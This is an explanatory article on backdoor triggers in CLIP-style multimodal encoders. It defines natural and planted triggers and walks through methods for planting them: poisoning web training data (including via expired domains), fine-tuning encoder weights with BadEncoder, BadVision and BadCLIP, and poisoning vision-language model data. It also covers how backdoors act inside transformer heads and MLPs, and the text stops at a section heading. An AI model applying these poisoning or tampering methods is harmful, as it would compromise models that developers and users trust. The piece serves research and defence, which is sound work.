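# Backdoor-like triggers in multimodal encoders: natural and planted features that override the input, and where they come from

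## What is an input-agnostic trigger, and what kinds are there?

A multimodal encoder is a neural network, or a pair of networks, that turns images and text into vectors in one shared space, so that a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" end up near each other. These vectors are called embeddings. The main example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Many later systems build on it. For example, the vision-language models LLaVA, BLIP2 and MiniGPT-4, which generate text and also take images as input, rely on CLIP image encoders (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025, *X-Transfer Attacks*).

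Some fixed patterns push a multimodal encoder towards the same output on almost any input. For example, a small checkerboard in the corner of a picture can make a dog, a bridge and a bowl of soup all come out as "banana". The pattern is called a trigger, and the output it leads to is its target. A trigger that works on nearly every input is input-agnostic. Attackers can plant a trigger by tampering with a model's data or training, and security researchers call the result a backdoor. But triggers also turn up in encoders that nobody is known to have attacked. *Assimilation Matters* (2025), a study of backdoor detection, describes a "natural backdoor feature" in OpenAI's official CLIP model. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports an unintentional backdoor in Conceptual Captions, a public dataset of about three million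 captioned web images, and in a popular open-source CLIP model.

### How CLIP matches images to text

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with text, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). One network encodes the image and another encodes the text. A linear projection gives both outputs the same number of dimensions, and CLIP scales each embedding to length 1. The dot product of two embeddings is therefore their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

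Training proceeds in batches of $N$ image–caption pairs, with $N$ = 32,768. Any image in the batch could in principle go with any caption, which makes about 1.07 billion possible pairings, and only 32,768 of them are real. The task is to pick those out. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, and $\tau$ for a number called the temperature. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

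$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s_{ki}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability that it assigns to the right image for caption $i$, out of all the images. The loss falls as both approach 1, so training draws each image towards its own caption and away from the other 32,767. The formula doesn't include what the image depicts, so any visual cue that helps identify the right caption lowers the loss, whether it is the object itself or something that tends to appear with it.

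The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply differences in similarity turn into differences in probability. CLIP learns it along with its other parameters. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and, to keep training stable, capped the multiplier on similarities, $1/\tau$, at 100, so $\tau$ could not fall below 0.01.

After training, the model can classify images without labelled examples of the classes, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a short description of each class ("a photo of a dog"), the text encoder embeds the descriptions, and the model picks the one whose embedding is closest to the image's. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.25 to "dog", 0.20 to "banana" and 0.18 to "bridge". Dividing these by a temperature of 0.01 gives 25, 20 and 18. The probabilities depend only on the differences between these scores, so "banana" gets $e^{-5}$, or 0.0067, times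 the weight of "dog", and "bridge" gets $e^{-7}$, or 0.0009, times the weight of "dog". The probabilities are about 99.2% for "dog", 0.7% for "banana" and 0.1% for "bridge".

Now suppose that a patch in the corner raises the similarity to "banana" from 0.20 to 0.30 and leaves the other two similarities unchanged. The model now gives "banana" 99.3% and "dog" 0.7%. A shift of 0.10, on a scale from −1 to 1, has reversed a nearly certain prediction.

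The low temperature makes the prediction look certain, but it doesn't cause the label to flip. At a temperature of 0.07, the probability of "dog" for the clean image would have been only about 54%, and the label would still have flipped at the same point, when the similarity to "banana" passed 0.25. A trigger has to close the gap between the right class and the target. That gap is often small, but it differs from image to image, and an input-agnostic trigger must close it on nearly all of them with the same pattern.

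### What counts as a trigger

For images, the standard description of a trigger is a patch formula. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) give it in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, and Huang and colleagues use the same one for CLIP in their work on detecting backdoor samples:

$$x' = (1 - m)\cdot x + m\cdot\delta$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the image with the trigger, $\delta$ the trigger's pattern and $m$ a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the original pixel stays where $m$ is 0 and the pattern replaces it where $m$ is 1. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021), the first study of backdoors in CLIP-style models, used a checkerboard 16 pixels square on an image 224 pixels square, so $m$ was 1 on 256 of the 50,176 pixels and 0 on the rest. If $m$ is instead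 0.2 everywhere and the pattern is a second picture, that picture appears faintly over the whole original.

Some triggers do not fit the formula. A colour filter or slight warping changes each pixel in a way that depends on its neighbours or on the whole image, and a trigger for a text encoder is a word or phrase. Tao and colleagues therefore treat the trigger more generally as a function $g$ that takes any input and returns an altered one.

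They then set four conditions for calling something a backdoor: the model works normally on clean inputs, adding the trigger makes it err by producing the target output, the same trigger does this on most inputs, and a person's reading of the input doesn't change. Their formal version combines the second and third conditions in one inequality, which requires the average loss between the model's output on $g(x)$ and the target label, over the inputs under attack, to be below a small threshold.

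The fourth condition rules out trivial cases. If a large photograph of a banana were pasted over every image, the model would label nearly all of them "banana", but so would a person, and the model would not be wrong. The trigger can still be visible. A person can see a yellow square in the corner of a dog photo and still recognize the dog. Backdoors differ in this respect from classic adversarial examples, which contain changes too faint for people to notice that an attacker computes separately for each image.

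In practice, nobody can put a human judgement inside an optimisation loop, so Tao and colleagues use a distance instead. The altered input has to stay close to the original, as measured by the number of changed pixels, the largest change to any pixel, or the difference in style. This is a rough substitute for human judgement. One of the attacks they list replaces half the picture, so that a car shares the frame with an aeroplane and the model answers "cat". A person would not say "cat", but would probably not describe the picture the same way as before either.

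Tao and colleagues count both universal and label-specific triggers as backdoors. Universal triggers are fully input-agnostic because they send inputs of every class to the target class. Label-specific triggers are not, because they work on only one victim class. For example, one might make a model classify cats as birds without changing how it classifies lorries.

### Planted, natural, universal, shortcut

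Four bodies of research, each with its own terms, cover patterns that override or bias a model's output. Attackers create planted backdoors. Natural backdoors, which some papers call inherent or unintentional, meet the same four conditions but occur in models that nobody is known to have attacked. Tao and colleagues found them in every ordinary image and text model they searched.

A universal perturbation is a single small change to pixel values, found by optimisation, that misleads a trained model on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Universal adversarial perturbations* with two requirements. The perturbation has to stay below a set size, and it has to change the model's label on at least a chosen share of images. They did not require the model to give any particular wrong label.

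A shortcut feature is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't part of what the answer describes. If most web pictures of one make of car carried the same dealer's watermark, an encoder could learn to treat the watermark as evidence of that make.

Three tests separate them: who caused the effect, whether all outputs go to one target, and whether it works on any input.

| | Who caused it? | One target for all outputs? | Works on any input? |
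|---|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | An attacker, through the data or the training | Yes, and the attacker chose it | Usually; label-specific triggers are the exception |
| Natural backdoor | Nobody, on purpose | Yes | Usually, with the same exception |
| Universal perturbation | Whoever computes the pattern, after training has ended | Only in targeted versions | On most images |
| Shortcut feature | A regularity in the training data | It favours the class it came with | Not necessarily; the rest of the image may outweigh it |

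The third test also excludes targeted poisoning, in which an attacker alters the training data so that the model gets one particular picture wrong. The method is much like planting a backdoor, but there is no trigger because there is no pattern that can be carried over to other pictures.

The four kinds are not sharply separated, and the distinction between natural backdoors and universal perturbations is the weakest. Tao and colleagues separate these two because a universal perturbation has no target label, alters only pixels and has to be imperceptible. Yet Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already found that their perturbations sent most images to a handful of "dominant labels", although they were not designed to favor any label. For the targeted perturbations in *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang and colleagues search for the pattern that brings images, on average, as close as possible to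 the embedding of a chosen sentence, without changing any pixel value by more than 12 steps out of 255. When such a pattern works on most images in an untampered encoder, it satisfies all four of Tao and colleagues' conditions, so it is a natural backdoor that is faint and spread over the whole image. The remaining difference is that a natural backdoor may also be a visible patch, a filter or a word.

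Planted backdoors and shortcut features overlap in their mechanism. An attacker who poisons training data adds the trigger to some images and gives them captions that name the target, so the trigger does help predict the caption. Huang and colleagues accordingly say that a backdoor attack aims to make the model learn a "shortcut correlation" between trigger and target. A shortcut that arose by accident can also become a natural backdoor if the encoder gives it enough weight to override everything else in the image.

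Planted and natural backdoors differ in how they got into the model. The four conditions apply to both, and Tao, Cheng and colleagues say that their definition does not depend on origin. The revised version of their study, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2024), compares the two to security holes in ordinary software, which a saboteur may have put there or a programmer may have left by mistake. The full history is seldom known for encoders trained on hundreds of millions of web images that no one has looked through. Calling a backdoor in such an encoder "natural" means only that no attack has come to light, though one may still have taken place.

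### What "attack success rate" measures

Nearly every study of triggers reports an attack success rate, but the term refers to at least two quantities. In backdoor research, it is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target. *CleanCLIP* (2023), a paper on defending CLIP against poisoned data, uses this definition and also reports clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on untouched images. Clean accuracy matters because users would soon notice a backdoor that ruined the model's ordinary performance.

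Studies of untargeted attacks have no target to count, so they measure damage. In *X-Transfer Attacks* the success rate is

$$\frac{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{adv}}}{s_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the model's score on clean images and $s_{\text{adv}}$ its score on the same images with the perturbation. The score can be classification accuracy, or a measure of caption quality where the victim is a vision-language model. The result can even be negative. With an older perturbation called AdvCLIP, the captions that one such model wrote for a standard image set scored slightly better than before, for a "success rate" of −0.9%.

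The two quantities can differ widely. Suppose a classifier has ten equally common classes and a clean accuracy of 90%, and a trigger makes it label every image "banana". The targeted success rate is 100%. Accuracy drops to 10%, because the real bananas still count as correct, so the relative loss is 80/90, or 89%. A pattern that made the model answer at random over the ten classes would also reduce accuracy to about 10%, with the same relative loss, but only about a tenth of the images would be labeled "banana". A high relative loss by itself is therefore no evidence of a backdoor-like trigger. Neither is a high fooling ratio, the share of images whose predicted label changes, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used.

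Reported attack success rates also differ in what they count. For targeted poisoning, Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and counted those that misclassified the chosen picture, so their figure of 40%, for three poisoned examples in three million, is a share of models. They followed the same protocol for backdoors, with 32 models for each setting, and reached 50% when they poisoned 0.01% of the data. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) instead counts images within a single trained model, with 300 patched test pictures for the backdoor experiments. Without knowing which was counted, a reader could take "50%" to mean that half of all models were wholly compromised or that every model failed on half its images.

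Because training dozens of models for each data point takes a lot of compute, Carlini and Terzis proposed the backdoor z-score, a measure that needs no class labels. It takes the average similarity between the embeddings of pairs of triggered images, subtracts the average for pairs of clean images, and divides by the spread among the clean pairs. (The printed formula divides by the variance, though they read the result in standard deviations.) In one of their backdoored models, random clean images had an average similarity of about 0.1 and triggered images 0.78, five standard deviations higher. They found that the chance of two images getting the same label rises exponentially with their similarity, so they use the score as a proxy for the success rate. The score measures only how closely triggered images cluster, so finding which target they match, if any, requires a separate comparison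 with the class descriptions.

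## How is a trigger planted in a multimodal encoder?

An attacker can plant a trigger by adding altered examples to the data a victim will train on, or by changing the weights of an already trained encoder and passing on the altered copy. Poisoning the data needs very little access but gives only loose control over the result. Changing the weights gives much finer control, but the victim has to use the attacker's copy.

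### Poisoning the training data

In 2021, Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models from scratch on a poisoned version of the Conceptual Captions dataset, with a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, as the image encoder. To poison the data, they pasted the same checkerboard onto many different images and paired each one with a caption from the training set that contained the name of the target class. For the target "basketball", a caption might describe a player attempting a dunk or a basketball hoop on the side of a house. They used an ordinary open-source CLIP training program, and the poisoning did not significantly lower any model's zero-shot accuracy.

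The variety of captions matters because CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together, and changing either one can lower the loss. Given a patched image and a caption about basketball, the model can move the image's embedding towards the caption's, the caption's towards the image's, or both. The attacker wants the image encoder to change. If every poisoned image had the same caption, the text encoder could lower the loss by shifting that one caption's embedding. With hundreds of different captions, it would have to shift them all, and Carlini and Terzis argue that moving the patched images' embeddings is then simpler.

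Huang and colleagues put the poisoning rate needed to attack CLIP at about 0.01%, while attacks on supervised classifiers generally need 1% to 10%. CLIP should be the harder target in one respect, because a supervised classifier's labels are fixed and the attacker can mislabel an image directly.

### Why a few hundred examples are enough

Much of that gap comes from expressing the poison as a percentage. In a dataset of three million pairs, 0.01% is 300 examples. Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned examples at 300 and varied the dataset from 50,000 pairs to three million, and the attack worked about equally well at every size. At 50,000 pairs, 300 examples are 0.6% of the data, close to the supervised range. CIFAR-10, a common test set in supervised backdoor research, has 50,000 training images, so a 1% rate there means 500 images. The attack's success seems to depend on whether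 the model has seen the trigger often enough. With only 75 poisoned examples, the attack held up until the dataset reached a million pairs and weakened at two and three million.

The contrastive loss helps explain why a few hundred poisoned images can often be enough. The images differ in everything except the checkerboard, so it is the one visual cue that links them all to captions about the target. No clean image contains the checkerboard, so training on clean images doesn't teach the model to ignore it. Carlini and Terzis trained on the 300 poisoned examples for 30 epochs, or passes through the data, so the model processed poisoned examples 9,000 times. With batches of 1,024 pairs and a poisoning rate of 0.01%, about one batch in ten contains a poisoned pair. In those batches, using the checkerboard to help pick the right caption out of 1,024 lowers the loss. Carlini and Terzis also point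 to overfitting. CLIP-style models have a larger gap between training and test performance than supervised models, which suggests that they retain more details of their training data.

The comparison also mixes different kinds of attack. The 1% that Carlini and Terzis cite for supervised learning is for clean-label attacks, in which the attacker must leave the labels correct, a stricter condition than the one they worked under. Huang and colleagues ran a clean-label attack on CLIP by adding the patch only to images whose captions already named the target, at a rate of 0.07%, seven times the rate they used for the ordinary version. This is still far below 1%, but the supervised figures come from other datasets and triggers, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to contrastive training itself.

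Larger models were easier to backdoor. Carlini and Terzis never succeeded with an encoder of one million parameters. At five million, backdoor z-scores ranged from 0.3 to 5.4 across runs, and at 30 million every run scored between 5.1 and 5.9. The position of the patch also mattered. With 75 poisoned examples, a patch that was always in the same corner gave a z-score of 2.5, while a patch in random positions gave nearly zero. Above about 300 examples, random placement produced the stronger backdoor, which worked wherever the patch appeared. The model apparently needs more examples to learn the pattern independently of its position.

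### Other triggers and another encoder

When Huang and colleagues repeated the patch attack on a ResNet-50 at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, with "banana" as the target, they got a success rate of 100%, compared with Carlini and Terzis's 50%. Part of the difference is that Carlini and Terzis's figure is a share of models, not of images. The captions may also have helped, because Huang and colleagues wrote theirs from templates that zero-shot classification also uses, such as "a photo of a banana". Carlini and Terzis assumed that their attacker didn't know those templates.

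Huang and colleagues also tried a second image encoder, ViT-B/16, and triggers from research on supervised learning. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into 16-by-16-pixel squares and processes them much as a language model processes words. The researchers did a rough search for the lowest poisoning rate that gave a high success rate.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Success on ResNet-50 | Success on ViT-B/16 |
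|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.01% (ResNet), 0.1% (ViT) | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Small patch, captions unchanged | 0.07% | 95.0% | 19.0% |
| Pattern from an image generator (BLTO) | 0.1% | 98.3% | 13.2% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 0.1% | 83.8% | 12.2% |
| Colour filter ("Nashville") | 0.1% | 78.7% | 41.4% |
| Faint second picture | 0.1% | 75.9% | 95.8% |
| Periodic signal | 0.1% | 67.3% | 82.9% |

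The often-quoted 0.01% poisoning rate therefore applies to only one trigger on one type of encoder. Most of the other combinations used ten times as much poisoned data, and several still failed on the transformer. The faint second picture and the periodic signal worked better on the transformer than on the ResNet, though, so the transformer isn't more robust to every trigger.

Few training runs and weak encoders limit what the table can show. Huang and colleagues report about 100 GPU-hours per attack and 1,800 in total for nine types of attack on two encoders. That is enough for only one training run per combination, so chance may account for some of the differences. The encoders' zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, was mostly between 15% and 17%, while the best of OpenAI's original CLIP models scored about 76%. The transformer with the BLTO trigger reached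 only 6.4%, so something besides the backdoor went wrong in that run.

### Tampering with a trained encoder

An attacker who can change the weights directly doesn't have to hope that training will pick up the trigger. The attacker writes down the desired behaviour as a loss and fine-tunes the encoder on it. The loss has two parts, which Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders for Large Vision Language Models*, formulate in terms of cosine similarity:

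$$L = -\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\cos\big(f(x\oplus\Delta),\,f_0(x^{*})\big)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\cos\big(f(x),\,f_0(x)\big)$$

Here $f_0$ is the original encoder, $f$ the altered one, $X$ a collection of ordinary images, $x\oplus\Delta$ an image with the trigger added and $x^{*}$ the attacker's chosen target picture. The first part of the loss is lowest when $f$ gives every triggered image the embedding that $f_0$ gives the target, and the second is lowest when every clean image keeps its original embedding. Without the second part, the encoder could satisfy the first by giving all images the target's embedding, which users would notice at once. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two parts. The loss uses no captions or class labels, so the attacker needs only a set of images.

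BadEncoder, which Jia, Liu and Gong published in 2022, is the best-known attack of this type. Its trigger is a fixed, visible patch, and it was designed for classifiers that other people build on the encoder. Liu and Zhang adapted it as a baseline for their own attack, BadVision, and their results show how the two parts of the loss can conflict. BadEncoder succeeded on 99% to 100% of images on EVA ViT-G/14, a large image encoder, but on an average of only 2.2% on the CLIP encoder ViT-L. The CLIP encoder's embeddings of clean images also changed, with an average similarity of only about 0.55 to the originals, and a vision-language model built on it performed badly even without the trigger. Liu and Zhang suggest that CLIP's smaller capacity couldn't support both the backdoor and normal behaviour. Because they were testing a competing attack outside its original setting, their figures don't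 show that BadEncoder fails on CLIP in the classification tasks it was designed for.

BadVision reduces the conflict by optimizing the trigger before changing the encoder. Liu and Zhang first keep the encoder fixed and search for a faint perturbation, at most 8 steps out of 255 per pixel, that moves images' embeddings towards the target's. They then fix this perturbation and fine-tune the encoder's weights, which now need to change less. On CLIP, ordinary images had a similarity of about 0.29 to the target picture. A perturbation computed for the original encoder raised this to about 0.56, and the complete attack raised it to 0.85, while clean images kept a similarity of 0.95 to their old embeddings. A third term in the loss makes the backdoor harder to detect.

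Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *BadCLIP*, also fit the trigger to the encoder, but they plant it with CLIP's ordinary loss. They continue training a finished CLIP model on a dataset in which a small fraction of the pairs are poisoned. The poisoned pairs pull triggered images towards the target and the clean pairs hold other images in place, so training still follows the two-part objective, although the loss has no separate term for each part.

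Liang and colleagues design their trigger to bring images close to both the text embedding of the target class and the embeddings of real pictures of the target. Matching the text embedding means that the weights need to change only a little. Matching the real pictures helps the backdoor survive if a user fine-tunes the encoder on clean data to remove possible backdoors. That data will include real pictures of the target, and if triggered images have similar embeddings, fine-tuning should do little to separate them. Liang and colleagues report that, with defences in place, their attack's success rate is 45.3 percentage points above that of earlier attacks.

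### Backdoors in the text encoder

There is much less research on text encoders. Carlini and Terzis report confirming that the text encoder can be attacked, but they focus on images because most earlier work did. Liang and colleagues' formal description allows for a text trigger alongside the visual one. Bai and colleagues (2024) present a different attack, also called BadCLIP. According to *C^2 Attack* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025), it places a learnable trigger in both encoders during prompt learning, an efficient way to adapt CLIP to a new task.

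In principle, the same two-part objective could plant a trigger in the text encoder, with a word or phrase in place of the patch. The encoder would be trained to map text containing the phrase to the target embedding and to leave the embeddings of all other text unchanged. An image search engine that embeds its users' queries would be vulnerable, but LLaVA would not, because it takes only the image encoder from CLIP.

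### How other models inherit the trigger

Training a good image encoder is expensive, so developers of vision-language models usually use a published one. Many also freeze it, leaving its weights unchanged while they train the language part. LLaVA freezes a CLIP encoder, and MiniGPT-4 freezes EVA.

A frozen encoder passes its backdoor on because the language part receives only the numbers that the encoder produces from the image. If a triggered photo of a bus gives nearly the same numbers as a picture of a cat, the language part will describe a cat. Training the language part on clean images doesn't correct this, because the tampered encoder behaves like the original on those images. The survey *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) notes that these attacks alter the geometry of the embeddings and not only a classifier's decision boundaries. Any model built on the embeddings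 therefore inherits the altered geometry.

Liu and Zhang tested this on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. They fine-tuned the two models' encoders on 5,000 images and measured the attack on 10,000 images from five other datasets. The attack counted as a success if the model's caption mentioned the main content of the target picture, such as a cat lying on a carpet. It succeeded on 100% of triggered images with LLaVA and 98% to 99% with MiniGPT-4. The perturbation computed for the untampered encoder succeeded on 10% to 53% of images with LLaVA and at most 3% with MiniGPT-4.

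The trigger disrupted question answering as well as captioning. Across eight tests of these tasks, it caused an average relative error of 77.6% in LLaVA, while LLaVA's scores on clean images fell by 1.4 on average. On triggered images, LLaVA answered 54% of yes-or-no questions correctly, about as well as guessing, and 14.7% of open-ended ones. The attack worked equally well, with no further tampering, on the larger LLaVA-13B, which has a different language model but uses the same encoder.

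Not every backdoor passes so reliably from an encoder to the models built on it. Carlini and Terzis found that a poisoned CLIP could be vulnerable as a zero-shot classifier while a separate classifier trained on its embeddings was not. They did not explain why. Liu and Zhang poisoned two smaller CLIP encoders with Carlini and Terzis's method and with the attack of Liang and colleagues, and the trigger raised the similarity to a chosen target picture by at most about 0.03. They argue that the picture's details get lost because CLIP compares images and captions in a small shared space, of 512 numbers for example. They also argue that although poisoning can tie a trigger to a label, the attacker can't predict exactly what features the triggered images will have. Precise control matters more for vision-language models, which read the encoder's internal features, and these can run to more than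 40,000 numbers. A poisoned encoder might still lead such a model to mention a banana, which is a much less demanding goal than the similarity to one specific picture that Liu and Zhang measured.

### Triggers that are already in the picture

In the attacks described so far, the attacker adds the trigger to an image. Concept Confusion, an attack by Hu and colleagues, instead uses a concept that some images already contain, such as water. A program scores every training image for the concept, and the attacker gives the top-scoring 1% the target label without changing any pixels. A model trained on this data should then assign pictures with water to the target class. If that class is "boat", the model should label a picture of a duck on a pond as a boat.

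Hu and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers built on CLIP image encoders and measured how often the attack succeeded on images that scored high for the trigger concept. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 100% for all ten concepts they list. It ranged from 93.5% to 96.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 90.0% to 93.6% on Tiny-ImageNet. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most about three percentage points.

Some of these results are weaker than they look. On CIFAR-10, "airplane" was both the target class and one of the ten trigger concepts, so a success with that trigger could simply be a correct answer. Another trigger concept was "oven", although CIFAR-10 contains only animals and vehicles. The images that scored highest for "oven" presumably shared some other visual property, so the trigger may not be the concept that its name suggests.

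Concept Confusion works only on images that contain the concept, so it also doesn't meet the definition of an input-agnostic trigger. It is closer to a deliberately planted shortcut feature. The experiments covered only fine-tuned classifiers, so they don't show how the altered encoder would behave in zero-shot classification or in a vision-language model.

### Attacks on complete vision-language models

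An attacker can also leave the encoder alone and poison the data a developer uses to train the language part. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) do this in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, a preprint from August. Their attacker doesn't have to choose the target before planting the backdoor, which all the attacks above require. They paste a small picture into the corner of each poisoned image and replace the caption with a description of the small picture. Because the small pictures vary, the model can't memorise one trigger and one answer, so it learns to describe whatever picture is in the corner and ignore the rest of the image. The attacker can then get a new caption by pasting in a new picture.

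On LLaVA-1.6, this succeeded for 92% of images with corner pictures that the model had not seen in training. But a clean LLaVA already described the corner picture in 43% of cases, as a person might. A disguised trigger separated the two models more clearly. Lin and colleagues computed a faint perturbation, at most 16 steps out of 255, that produces roughly the same encoder features as the corner picture without showing it. It succeeded on 86% of images with the poisoned model and under 2% with the clean one. Two older attacks that tie each trigger to a fixed answer scored 0% on a target that was not part of the poisoning. Since the encoder stays frozen, this backdoor is in the language part, and another model that uses the same encoder would not inherit it.

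In Lin and colleagues' poisoned data, image and caption visibly disagree, which could give the attack away. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CBV*, keep the captions correct. They use an image generator to make natural-looking pictures that carry the features of triggered images, aiming to make the model say "dog" when a triggered image shows people. They report captioning success rates of 84% to 88% on four vision-language models, compared with less than 15% for earlier clean-label methods. Those rates came from poisoning 5% of the data. At 2%, the success rate on LLaVA-1.5 was about 60%.

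### Which attacks are realistic?

Data poisoning requires the least of the attacker. Carlini and Terzis argue that anyone who can post images on the internet could attempt it, because developers collect training data from the web without checking it by hand. However, the attacker can't be sure that a particular dataset will include the posted images.

Attackers can plant poisoned images more reliably by buying expired web domains. Large image datasets usually circulate as lists of links with captions, and each user downloads the images from the original websites. When a domain's registration lapses, a new owner can choose which images the old links return. Huang and colleagues cite work by Carlini and others (2024) showing that attackers could poison 0.01% of a web-scale dataset this way, and they give the price as $10. Because of dead links, Huang and colleagues could obtain only 2.3 million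 of the roughly three million image-caption pairs in Conceptual Captions.

That 0.01% matches the rate that was enough in the experiments, but the effective rate for any one target would be lower. The buyer of a domain controls the pictures but not the captions, which are already in the list, so only pictures whose captions happen to mention the target would be useful. The experiments were also smaller. Carlini and Terzis tested backdoors on at most three million pairs, while OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million. At that scale, the attacker needs 40,000 poisoned examples if the rate is what matters, but a few hundred or a few thousand might be enough if it's the number.

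Tampering with an encoder takes comparatively few resources. BadVision took about eight hours of computing, and neither BadVision nor BadEncoder requires any knowledge of the models that others will build with the encoder. However, the attacker must get victims to download the altered copy. Downloading CLIP from OpenAI's own release avoids this risk unless the attacker tampered with the release itself, but a fine-tuned version from an unknown account on a model-sharing site could carry a trigger.

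Concept Confusion, by Hu and colleagues, makes the strongest assumption, which is that the attacker fully controls both the data and the training of the final classifier. This fits the case of a company that buys a finished model from a dishonest supplier. Lin and colleagues and Guo and colleagues assume only that a developer fine-tunes on data from an untrusted source. This is plausible because such datasets can be small. The clean set that Lin and colleagues used had 3,500 image–caption pairs. A developer could check that many by hand, but would be much less likely to catch the attack by Guo and colleagues, which uses natural-looking pictures and correct captions.

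## What changes inside the encoder when a planted trigger is present?

Most research on what a planted trigger does inside an encoder concerns transformers, the type of network used in ViT-B/16 and CLIP's text encoder. A transformer splits its input into tokens and represents each as a vector of at least several hundred numbers. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. In an image, it is a square patch, and ViT-B/16 divides an image 224 pixels square into 196 of them. The image encoder adds a class token, which starts out the same for every image and collects information from the other tokens. CLIP computes the image embedding from the class token's final vector.

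Each layer updates the token vectors in two steps. First, several attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes weights that add up to 1 across the tokens it can draw on, and adds a weighted sum of their contents to that token's vector. Then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. Information from a patch in the corner of a picture can therefore reach the class token only through attention.

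### Splitting an image embedding into a sum

Both steps add something to a token's vector instead of replacing it, so the final vector is a sum of everything that the layers added. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, use this to split up CLIP's image embedding. Leaving aside a normalisation step that they treat separately, the embedding of image $I$ before scaling to length 1 is

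$$M(I) = P z_0 + \sum_{l} P a_l + \sum_{l} P m_l$$

Here $z_0$ is the class token's starting vector, $a_l$ is what the attention heads of layer $l$ add to the class token, $m_l$ is what that layer's MLP adds, and $P$ is the projection into the space that images and text share. Each $a_l$ is a sum over heads and image tokens, so we can also compute the contribution of a single head or a single square of the picture.

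All the terms lie in the shared space, so each can be compared with a text embedding. In the earlier example, adding a patch to a dog photo raises its similarity to "banana" from 0.20 to 0.30. Suppose the last layer's heads contribute 0.06 of the similarity without the patch and 0.15 with it, all other heads contribute 0.10 and 0.11, and everything else contributes 0.04 in both cases. The last layer's heads then account for 0.09 of the 0.10 increase.

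In CLIP models not known to have been attacked, zero-shot classification relies mostly on the direct contributions of the late attention layers. Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated all the MLPs, replacing their direct contributions with averages over the ImageNet validation images. Zero-shot accuracy fell by only one to three percentage points (from 75.3% to 74.1% on ViT-L/14). Mean-ablating the attention layers made little difference until they reached the last four, where accuracy dropped sharply. Many of the late heads specialise in one property, such as colour, location or the number of objects. Waterbirds is a test set in which the background is a misleading cue to the type of bird. Removing the heads associated with that cue raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 48% to 73%, so a shortcut feature can depend on a few identifiable heads.

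### Patches affect heads, whole-image triggers affect MLPs

*A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of decomposition to backdoored models and found that the affected components depend on the type of trigger. Local patches mainly change the contributions of attention heads, and the affected heads are concentrated in the last layer. Perturbations spread over the whole image mainly change the contributions of MLPs in several late layers. A patch trigger doesn't affect every head in the last layer, and some heads there keep their original roles, such as representing colour or location.

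The result for patches fits how transformers work, since a small patch occupies only a few tokens and heads have to pick those tokens out and carry their information to the class token. The result for whole-image triggers is more surprising, because MLPs contribute little directly in a clean CLIP. Such a backdoor apparently uses a route to the embedding that ordinary classification hardly needs. *GARD* (2026), a proposed defence for CLIP-type models, uses a similar division, searching for both whole-image and local changes that displace embeddings. Its ablation tests indicate that the two searches expose different weaknesses, the first associated with spread-out triggers and the second with concentrated ones.

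The decomposition counts only direct contributions, so it can miss earlier steps in the mechanism. An early layer might detect the checkerboard and write a signal into some image tokens, and a head in the last layer might then copy that signal to the class token. The decomposition would attribute the whole effect to that head. Gandelsman and colleagues explicitly exclude such indirect effects.

If a component's contribution changes when the trigger is present, that shows only a correlation. The component may push the embedding towards "banana", or it may respond to the patch harmlessly, as any head sensitive to texture might. To establish a cause, researchers have to alter the component and see whether the output changes.

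He and colleagues turned their findings into two defences that work while the model is in use. One detects affected heads and repairs their representations, and the other rejects images for which too many heads are affected. They report that both were effective in experiments. The repair provides better evidence about causes, because correcting the heads could stop the misclassification only if the trigger's effect passed through them. Rejecting images requires only a reliable correlation with the trigger, and the same is true of other detectors of triggered inputs, such as *BackdoorIDS* (2026). Both defences rely on attention heads, so they are a weaker test of the claim that whole-image triggers act through MLPs.

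An attacker who edits weights directly can probably choose which component carries the backdoor. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) describes a defence that implants a backdoor-like response in one selected MLP layer of CLIP and uses the strength of that response to detect adversarial images. The pattern He and colleagues found may therefore describe where training tends to put a backdoor rather than where one has to be.

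### Removing the trigger's direction from the weights

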